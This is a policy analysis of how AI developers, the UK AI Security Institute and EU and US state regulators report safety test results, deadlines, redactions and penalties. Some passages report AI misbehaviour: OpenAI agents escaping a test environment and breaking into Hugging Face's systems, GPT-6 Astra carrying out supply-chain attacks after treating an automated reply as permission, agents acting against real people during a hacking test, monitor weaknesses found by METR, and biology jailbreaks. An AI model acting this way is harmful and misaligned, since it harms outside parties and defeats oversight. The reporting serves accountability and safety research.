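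Opus 5 is another case in which a system card included a public body's judgement of cyber ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi reports that UK AISI found the model's performance broadly similar to that of Mythos 5 but modestly worse. This comes closer to the example pledge than anything in the Astra chapters, but the comparison helps only readers who know how dangerous Mythos 5 is. The tester was British and the company American, and the pledge requires testing by "a public body" without specifying which country's. A government that relied on another country's institute would need to say so.

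Developers don't have to repeat such an arrangement, and Anthropic reportedly kept UK AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 before its release. An institute named in one system card can be missing from the next, and readers may not learn why.

Anthropic marks some omissions clearly. The contents list of its report on catastrophic risks, a longer document than a system card, has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of the model's files. Readers can tell that something is missing and roughly where, which they can't do when a company leaves out a test without saying so.

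Outsiders have begun to review the cards themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, but did not test the models. Reviews like this can catch a vague claim or a test that a company has quietly dropped since its last card, but they can't establish whether a reported score is correct.

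### What companies promised to publish

Most of this reporting began as a voluntary promise. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, including before deployment, and to set thresholds for risks they would not accept. They also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they did this, unless that would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the details with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

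The clause sets no deadline and doesn't require a particular document. The company decides whether publication would increase risk, what counts as commercially sensitive, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. A company could withhold a whole set of test results from the public, give them to its government, and reasonably claim to have met its commitment.

The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting, and this mattered in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March as an experimental version and published a model card about three weeks later, in mid-April. The label made little difference to people already using the model, who had no account of its safety tests. Even a promise to report "at release" would have left open whether an experimental version counts.

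Google has since moved closer to its competitors. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework the same month. Its policy on outside testing is still loose. Charnock and colleagues quote the 2026 version of the framework, in which Google DeepMind promises to include external evaluations "as appropriate". Anthropic uses the same phrase in its policy, and OpenAI commits to working with outside testers "when available and feasible". Any of these companies could release a model that no outsider had tested without breaking its policy, as long as it had decided that testing was inappropriate or not feasible.

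*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the organisation SaferAI, measured how little such frameworks commit companies to. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

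The transparency criteria belong to a group called risk governance, where the median score was 20%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%, and this 55-point gap was the widest in the study. The governance scores also cover subjects such as board oversight and audit, so they are only a rough guide to how willing companies are to share test results. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check a draft system card against the underlying results before publication.

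The SaferAI researchers scored companies on their written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI's Astra card, for example, contains far more than the company had promised to publish. But a company can drop a voluntary practice without breaking a promise, and the researchers found that some companies had already weakened their written commitments without clearly explaining why.

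### Evaluators who publish under their own name

An outside evaluator that publishes its own report can decide what to emphasize and say what it was unable to do. METR, which tests models for several developers, published two such reports in 2026. Both concern how companies use AI internally, so neither strictly covers a pre-deployment test, but the same publication terms would work equally well for one.

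In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

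These admissions help readers judge how far to trust the findings. A similar admission by an outside tester appears in a developer's card only if the developer includes it. OpenAI did include Apollo's and UK AISI's complaints about lack of time, but readers can't tell from a card whether the developer left out other caveats.

An evaluator that publishes under its own name still lacks full control over its report. The developer normally reads the draft first, and has good reasons to. Evaluators who work in a company's offices may come across trade secrets by accident, and a report might describe a security hole that the company hasn't yet closed. Developers also worry that a report will damage their reputation or expose them to legal claims. The redaction terms of the OpenAI investigation were so broad that the company could in principle have removed nearly every finding. METR and Redwood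 were able to publish a detailed report, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but readers had to rely on the company's restraint.

Charnock and colleagues recommend narrower terms. The developer would see the report before publication but could redact only defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Detailed reports would appear at least every three months, and the developer would publish a response with a plan for the recommendations it accepted. These terms seem workable, though the two sides could still disagree about whether a passage was sensitive or merely embarrassing, and someone would have to settle the dispute.

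Both companies have since promised more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. How much the public learns will depend on the redaction terms in the contracts, which could keep evaluators from publishing much of what they see.

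### When a developer can block a report

An exit clause that lets a company block testers' reports damages the public record more than the number of blocked reports suggests, because the company has most reason to block the ones with the worst findings.

Suppose evaluators run ten tests and find a serious problem in four, and developers block three of those four reports. The public sees the other seven, one of which describes a serious problem, so the rate of serious problems appears to be 14% when it is actually 40%. In general, if a share *p* of tests finds a serious problem, and developers block a share *b* of the reports on those tests and none of the others, the share of published reports with a serious problem is *p*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *pb*). If developers block every bad report, the published record shows no serious problems, whatever the true rate.

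Every report in this example could be honest and accurate, but readers would be misled if they treated the published reports as a fair sample of the tests. The same problem affects the outside findings in system cards, because the developer decides which ones to include. The Astra card contains several unfavourable findings, so OpenAI doesn't remove them all, but outsiders can't tell what share of such findings it kept.

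An exit clause can affect reports even if no developer ever uses it. An evaluator who knows that a harsh report may never be published has a reason to soften it, and may also want the company's cooperation on the next model. Readers would then see a complete set of mild reports, with no blocked report to make them suspicious.

Outsiders can partly correct for unpublished reports if the purpose and dates of every engagement still become public. In the example, they would know that there had been ten tests and seven reports, and could work out that between one and four of the tests (10% to 40%) had found a serious problem. That range is wide, but it includes the true rate, and outsiders would know which three tests to ask about.

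Developers have a legitimate interest in holding back a report that would help attackers. But redacting the dangerous passages, or delaying publication until the company fixes the flaw, would deal with most such cases. That makes a permanent right to block everything hard to justify on security grounds.

### What the cards answer

System cards cover the models a company has chosen to report on, but nobody outside the company compiles them into a full list of frontier releases. Most tests take place before release, often on a near-final version, and the card normally appears on release day. Developers do most of the testing, which can be extensive, with help from private evaluators and sometimes UK AISI, though outside testers may get only a few days. The cards are more informative than the joint reports of 2024 about what the test results led to, since OpenAI described the safeguards it added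 because of its own Critical rating. However, it did not say whether UK AISI's or Apollo's findings changed anything.

Neither company gives the example pledge much support. UK AISI's judgement of Opus 5 is evidence that a public body tested that model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's card for Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly released, doesn't report a misuse test by any public body.

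## What the UK institute publishes on its own

Developers choose which of UK AISI's findings appear in their system cards, but the institute also publishes findings of its own choosing. Since 2025, it has published some results for named models and combined others to describe general trends. It has shared some results only with developers or other parts of government.

### The institute's rule

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's technology department, DSIT, promised that the institute would "appropriately share" its findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, partner countries and the public. DSIT also argued that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. From the start, then, some results were likely to stay inside government.

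In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI wrote, "We aim to publish a select portion of our evaluation results". It withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a test. Because it couldn't test every released model, it chose which ones to test by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. It gave no such criteria for choosing which results to publish.

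When the institute set out this rule, it didn't say whether developers may read or veto a draft. The restriction on proprietary information suggests that they have some say, since a company knows best which of its information is secret. Companies also have influence because the tests are voluntary. In 2025, according to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Either company could refuse next time, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1.

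The institute's first published results, in May 2024, identified the models only by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) listed five (red, purple, green, blue and yellow) and noted that nobody outside the institute knew whether it had tested the latest versions. In October 2024 the institute said it had reported on four models, and without names a reader can't tell which count is right. By then it had run several pre-deployment tests, but it didn't publish its first report on a named model until a month later.

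### Cyber results for named models

After the o1 report of December 2024, UK AISI's blog had no post devoted to testing a single named model until April 2026, when it published one on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April but did not put it on general release. The institute had early access to it, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute's report was out by 14 April, when the programmer Simon Willison discussed it on his blog (Willison 2026).

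In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI reported that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could do before April 2025. UK AISI then tested the model on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network to break into) with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

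The range had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the industrial part.

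On 30 April the institute published a similar report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available (Willison, 2026). GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Two weeks earlier, the institute had reported 73% for Mythos Preview. The tasks or the computing budget may have changed, but readers could notice the difference only because both reports named Mythos Preview.

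Two weeks after that, the institute had scores for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A citation of "the Mythos Preview result" from spring 2026 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

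### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and published its own report 25 days later. OpenAI had already included part of the finding in the Astra card, so Gooding could write about it at launch in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

The test measured how often the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others install. The institute ran the test in a simulation and switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement.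 It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's card gives a lower figure, 60 of 499 runs (12%), for what seems to be the same behaviour. The two figures may come from different set-ups or count different things. Someone who read only the card would see the lower figure and no comparison with earlier models on the same test.

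On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a much harder range called Zero Energy. The institute built it over five months and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

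The institute listed many caveats, including a mistake of its own. A badly configured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer computers, so they started closer to the goal than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the range also had no security staff to respond to an attack, and that one of Windows' protections was off because it clashed with the simulation. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker, which is the more direct test of misuse.

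The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the Prime Minister saw the Zero Energy findings before the public did. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the report. OpenAI told TRT Haber that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards.

### Kimi K3

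The institute worked with CAISI, its American counterpart, on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers, by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July. This was too late to count as a pre-deployment test, but it came before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them.

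In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institutes measured how far the model got in turning each of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model (one with published weights) at cyber tasks. Astra later scored 100% on the same set. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, which the strongest models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

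Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, a cyber range, and finished it once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

Although the report was about a named model, they also mentioned that four publicly released closed-weight models, which they did not name in the text, had already finished The Last Ones. A reader of the earlier reports could identify GPT-5.5 but would have to guess the other three.

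The assessment probably had little effect on Moonshot's plans. The company later published the weights (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). UK AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 after that release on the same basis as other open-weight models (UK AISI), but its blog listed no such follow-up by late November.

The table compares the publication dates with the models' releases. None of the reports appeared before the model did.

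| Model | Release | UK AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026, no general release | By 14 April |
| GPT-5.5 | Generally available by 30 April | 30 April |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, with weights due by 27 July | 23 July, with CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 28 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | 1 December |

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December, is much broader than the reports on single models. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. DSIT announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that it would become a regular publication. The institute intended the report to show general trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The report's charts mostly show scores by release date, with a line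 tracking the best result so far.

The report contains the kind of biology findings that the institute left out of the 2024 joint reports. On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, experts with PhDs scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, which implies about 61%. In another study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. This study comes much closer to measuring help with misuse than the multiple-choice questions of 2024 did, but the report doesn't identify the models.

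The report's comparison of "Model A" and "Model B" shows most clearly what readers lose when results are pooled and models are not named. The institute tried to get each model to answer requests about biological misuse by finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. For Model A, an expert needed 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. Model B, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new kind of attack. The jailbreaks got the models to comply 98% and 89% of the time, respectively.

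Without the models' names, a hospital choosing between two AI products can't tell whether one of them is Model A, and a member of parliament can't ask the developer whether it has fixed the weakness. The improvement is also hard to interpret. DSIT's press release described it as happening "between model generations", but the institute called A and B only "two leading AI systems". If they came from different companies, the gap could reflect a difference in how much each company spends on safeguards. The report gives some reason to suspect this, since the institute found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took specialists many hours.

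The line for the best result so far also does not show models that score below an earlier one. Suppose the institute had included Heron, the hypothetical model that completed 22 of 40 tasks (55%), after an earlier model had completed 26 (65%). The line would have stayed at 65%. Such a line is useful for judging how dangerous the strongest models have become, but a public body could leave several models out without changing it.

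The government can also know that published pooled results are out of date before the public does. The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 the institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months, which it disclosed in May. Task length would grow almost sixfold in a year at the internal rate, compared with nearly threefold at the published one. For about three months, anyone planning their defences on the published figure was assuming much slower growth than the government was.

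### How many tested models have a report

UK AISI says it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. The titles and summaries on its blog up to then named five of them, or fewer than one in six. Two were the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, from the joint reports. The other three were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, all tested for misalignment (acting against people's intentions) and covered in one post. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute had published only two detailed evaluations.

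Coverage improved in 2026, when the institute added the five models in the table above and two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The total of 30 is a year old, so it can't be used to calculate the share for 2026.

Counting only tests made before release would be more useful for the example pledge. Joint reports, system cards, company statements and the institute's own posts show that it tested at least eight models before release: the upgraded Sonnet, o1, o3, Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Six of them appear in a published UK evaluation, alone or with others, while o3 and Opus 5 have no post of their own. The true share may be lower than six out of eight, because a test that neither the institute nor the company mentioned would be missing from both numbers.

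UK AISI also names eleven other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, in the captions of its Mythos Preview report, where it used them for comparison. Readers can tell that the institute tested these models, but not whether it did so before their release. All eleven are from OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute's blog index shows partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft but no post devoted to a Google or Microsoft model. The institute may not have tested any, or it may have tested some without publishing the results.

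### For and against choosing what to publish

The institute has good reasons to withhold some of its work. Publishing its tasks would spoil its held-out tests, and it says it left the details of high-risk tasks out of the Trends Report because of the risk of misuse. Companies may also share more if they expect the institute to be discreet. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute uses its findings to help companies strengthen their safeguards, which can make users safer even if the public never reads the findings.

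These arguments support withholding methods, and often scores, but they are weaker for the names of models. A list of tested models wouldn't tell an attacker how to do anything, although naming a model with an unrepaired weakness could direct attackers to it. That concern would justify withholding Model A's name until its developer had fixed the problem, but not indefinitely.

Outsiders can't see how the institute decides what to publish. Its 2026 reports fit several possible rules. It may publish when a model sets a new record, which would explain the reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, or when the developer doesn't object. It may also publish cyber results but keep biology results secret, since none of the named evaluations from 2026 gives a biology score.

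The meaning of a missing report depends on which rule the institute follows. If the institute publishes only when a model sets a record, a missing report suggests that the model did nothing new. If developers can object to publication, it might mean that the results were embarrassing. A reader who doesn't know the rule can't draw either conclusion. In a series by members of the international network of institutes, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advised evaluators to share enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. Readers can't easily do that without knowing how the institute chooses what to publish.

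Some evidence suggests that the institute doesn't simply protect companies or itself. The Astra findings were awkward for OpenAI, and in the summer of 2026 the institute disclosed a failure in its own testing. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also explained that it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its comparison of open-weight models because they were candidates to be the strongest of their kind. A similar explanation for each decision to publish would answer most of the objection.

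### The five questions

Outsiders know some of the models that UK AISI has tested, but have no full list. The institute tested at least eight before release, but published its own reports on them on or after the day the models were released or announced. It is a public body, and its cyber reports show serious testing with clearly stated limits. Its biology results are public only in pooled form, so an outsider can't confirm the biology half of the example pledge for any model the institute has tested since 2025. Outsiders also mostly can't see what happens as a result of the tests. The government says that developers use the findings to improve their safeguards, but the institute has no power to stop a release.

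## Confidential filings in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

The UK's tests are voluntary, but the European Union and three American states require developers to report on their own testing. Developers make some of this information public and give some to a regulator in confidence.

The EU's regulator should receive nearly all the relevant results of a developer's tests on a new model, while the public may get only a short summary. In California, New York and Illinois, developers publish a summary of the results but don't have to give the state a fuller version. Their regular confidential filings there cover the risks of using models inside the company.

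### Model reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. One way to meet these duties is to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a safety and security chapter for these models. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that don't sign can show compliance in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

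A signatory must write a model report before it puts a model on the EU market, and must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the report. The report must include all test results that help in understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring, and how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. The Code lists hacking and help with biological weapons among the abilities that can create such risks, so it covers the same subjects as the example pledge.

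The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks, so the AI Office's staff can read some of the evidence themselves. If a fault affects a share *f* of a test's outputs, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵. That is about 97% for a fault in half of the outputs, 41% for a fault in a tenth of them, and 5% for a fault in a hundredth. If the AI Office asks for fifty samples, the chance of catching the one-in-ten fault rises above 99%. The AI Office still has to trust that the developer picked the samples at random.

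Besides results, the developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, how much safety margin it allowed, and what changes would invalidate that judgement. It describes how it decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and, in general terms, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The limitations would interest attackers and the plans would interest competitors, so developers have good reasons not to publish either.

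The developer must also tell the AI Office what access and resources outside testers had, or arrange for the testers to do so directly. It must supply any available reports by these testers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and if it used no outside testers, it must justify that. This partly fixes the problem with system cards, where the developer chooses which outside findings to mention. But a developer that used an exit clause to block a report could argue that the report isn't "available".

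### Deadlines and confidentiality in the EU

A developer must give the AI Office access to the model report by the time the model goes on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead with the release and describe any major changes in the overall risk landscape, but it does not have to include the test results.

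Suppose the company behind the hypothetical Heron model signed the Code and released the model on Monday 1 June. With the full extension, its complete report would be due on Monday 22 June. Until then, the AI Office would have the company's argument that Heron was safe enough to sell, but perhaps not the evidence. Even without the extension, the company could file on release day, so the Code sets aside no time for the AI Office to examine the information before a release.

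The developer has to update the report when something seriously undermines its case for release, such as a new ability or an incident. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. A later version of Heron with more training would need a new assessment before release if the changes seriously undermined the original case. The AI Office can find out whether anyone made that assessment, but an outsider comparing a test on an old version with the product on sale usually can't.

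Developers can't redact the report they give the AI Office unless national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American companies whose models the US government has tested in secret, because the AI Office won't see classified findings that a company can't legally disclose.

Outsiders can't read the report. Under the Code, the AI Office will handle what it receives in accordance with Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. The developer can remove anything from it that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

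Signatories promise to publish the summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they don't need to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model under the Code's criteria. The Code sets no deadline for publication. A developer could give the AI Office hundreds of pages on the day of release and, if it judged a summary unnecessary, publish nothing. The AI Office could disagree, but outsiders wouldn't know what those pages contained.

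Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says the rules become enforceable in 2026 only for new models, and in 2027 for those already on the market. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a misleading answer to a request for information.

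It isn't clear whether the Commission has yet used these powers to challenge a model report. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, so it doesn't oblige the AI Office to announce when it asks for more samples or rejects a company's reasoning. The public record would look much the same whether the powers were making developers more careful or the AI Office was still reading the first reports.

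### California's two kinds of report

California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It places the most duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

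Such a company must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date and intended uses, and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third parties were involved. A system card can serve as the transparency report, so companies must now by law publish some of what they once published voluntarily. Giving an unreleased model to an institute for testing doesn't count as a release.

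When system cards were voluntary, a company that published nothing had at most broken a promise, but a large developer that now releases a frontier model in California without a report breaks the law. An outsider who collected these reports would have something close to a dated list of the big companies' frontier releases, the information most needed to check the example pledge.

That list would still leave out a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold. It could also leave out some modified models, because each company describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to report.

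The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For biology, expert-level help with making or releasing a weapon is enough to qualify, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. The Heron test measured how much the model would help a moderately skilled attacker who stayed in charge of the attack, so Heron's developer might not have to report the result, even though the test is just what the example pledge asks for.

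Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summary might cover a model that a company's own researchers have used for months before release. The office sees only the release test results that the company publishes on its website.

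The emergency office may show the internal-use summaries only to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that releasing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Late amendments to the California bill moved the internal-use assessments from public disclosure to confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the final bill. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, a start date that would have given the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement.

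### Redactions, pooled reports and penalties in California

A developer can redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers should therefore be able to tell when material has been removed, as they can with Anthropic's redacted appendix.

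Nobody has the job of comparing the redacted version with the original. The developer doesn't send the original to the state, and the Office of Emergency Services has no duty to review redactions. The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, could presumably demand the original in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to suspect the developer. A company that removed an embarrassing score and called it a trade secret would probably get away with it unless an employee spoke up.

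From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of pooled, anonymised information about critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries or any test results, so it won't reveal how many models companies tested or how many did badly.

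A large developer that fails to file a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group, while the EU allows fines of up to 3%. The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This protects a company that tested honestly and reached a wrong answer, but it also makes it harder to punish a company whose testing was merely weak.

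SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract required the developer to keep a government test secret, the developer might be able to leave that test out of its transparency report.

### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York rewrote its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to bring it closer to California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its public transparency report and redaction rule are almost identical to California's. Developers send the internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than every three months. In California, the developer only has to state its schedule in writing.

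New York's office can also share the summaries with other government bodies, so a warning in a filing could reach a federal testing centre, which might have the expertise to act on it. California's law expressly lets its agencies share incident reports and employees' complaints but doesn't mention the summaries. The public would not see the warning in a New York filing, because the copies are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law.

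The exemption for the original summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to summaries filed under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook this, since the act also provides for developers to submit the summaries confidentially, but someone requesting a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

New York's annual report, due from 2028, can be broader than California's. Besides pooled information on incidents, the office may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. For example, it could state how many internal-use assessments it had received and how many had found a serious risk. It must also publish a list of the large developers registered with it, but it doesn't have to list their models. It can also consider adding reporting requirements through regulation.

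Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it takes effect in January 2027 and includes transparency reports, periodic internal-use summaries and an exemption from the state's freedom-of-information law. A yearly audit sets it apart. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

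A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. The report also covers the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

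The auditor checks the company's conduct and need not test the models itself. For example, if a company's framework promises an outside test for biological misuse before every release, the auditor can find out whether those tests took place. A company that skipped one would have to publish a report in which the auditor explained the lapse, though possibly a year after the model went on sale.

However, the developer redacts the audit report before officials or the public see it. Latham & Watkins explain that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and that the state emergency agency and the attorney general also get only a redacted copy. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. The auditor knows what the developer removed, but the law firms' accounts don't mention any duty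 to object. The independent audit therefore gives Illinois officials better information than California's have, but less direct access to evidence than the AI Office has under the EU Code.

The table compares the main rules. New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, except for the Illinois audit.

| | EU (signatories of the Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
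| What the developer files | A full model report | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; a statement identifying the company and its owners | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; a company disclosure statement; a yearly audit report from 2028 |
| With whom | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency; the audit report also goes to the attorney general |
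| By when | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Summaries every quarter; the audit report within 30 days of its completion |
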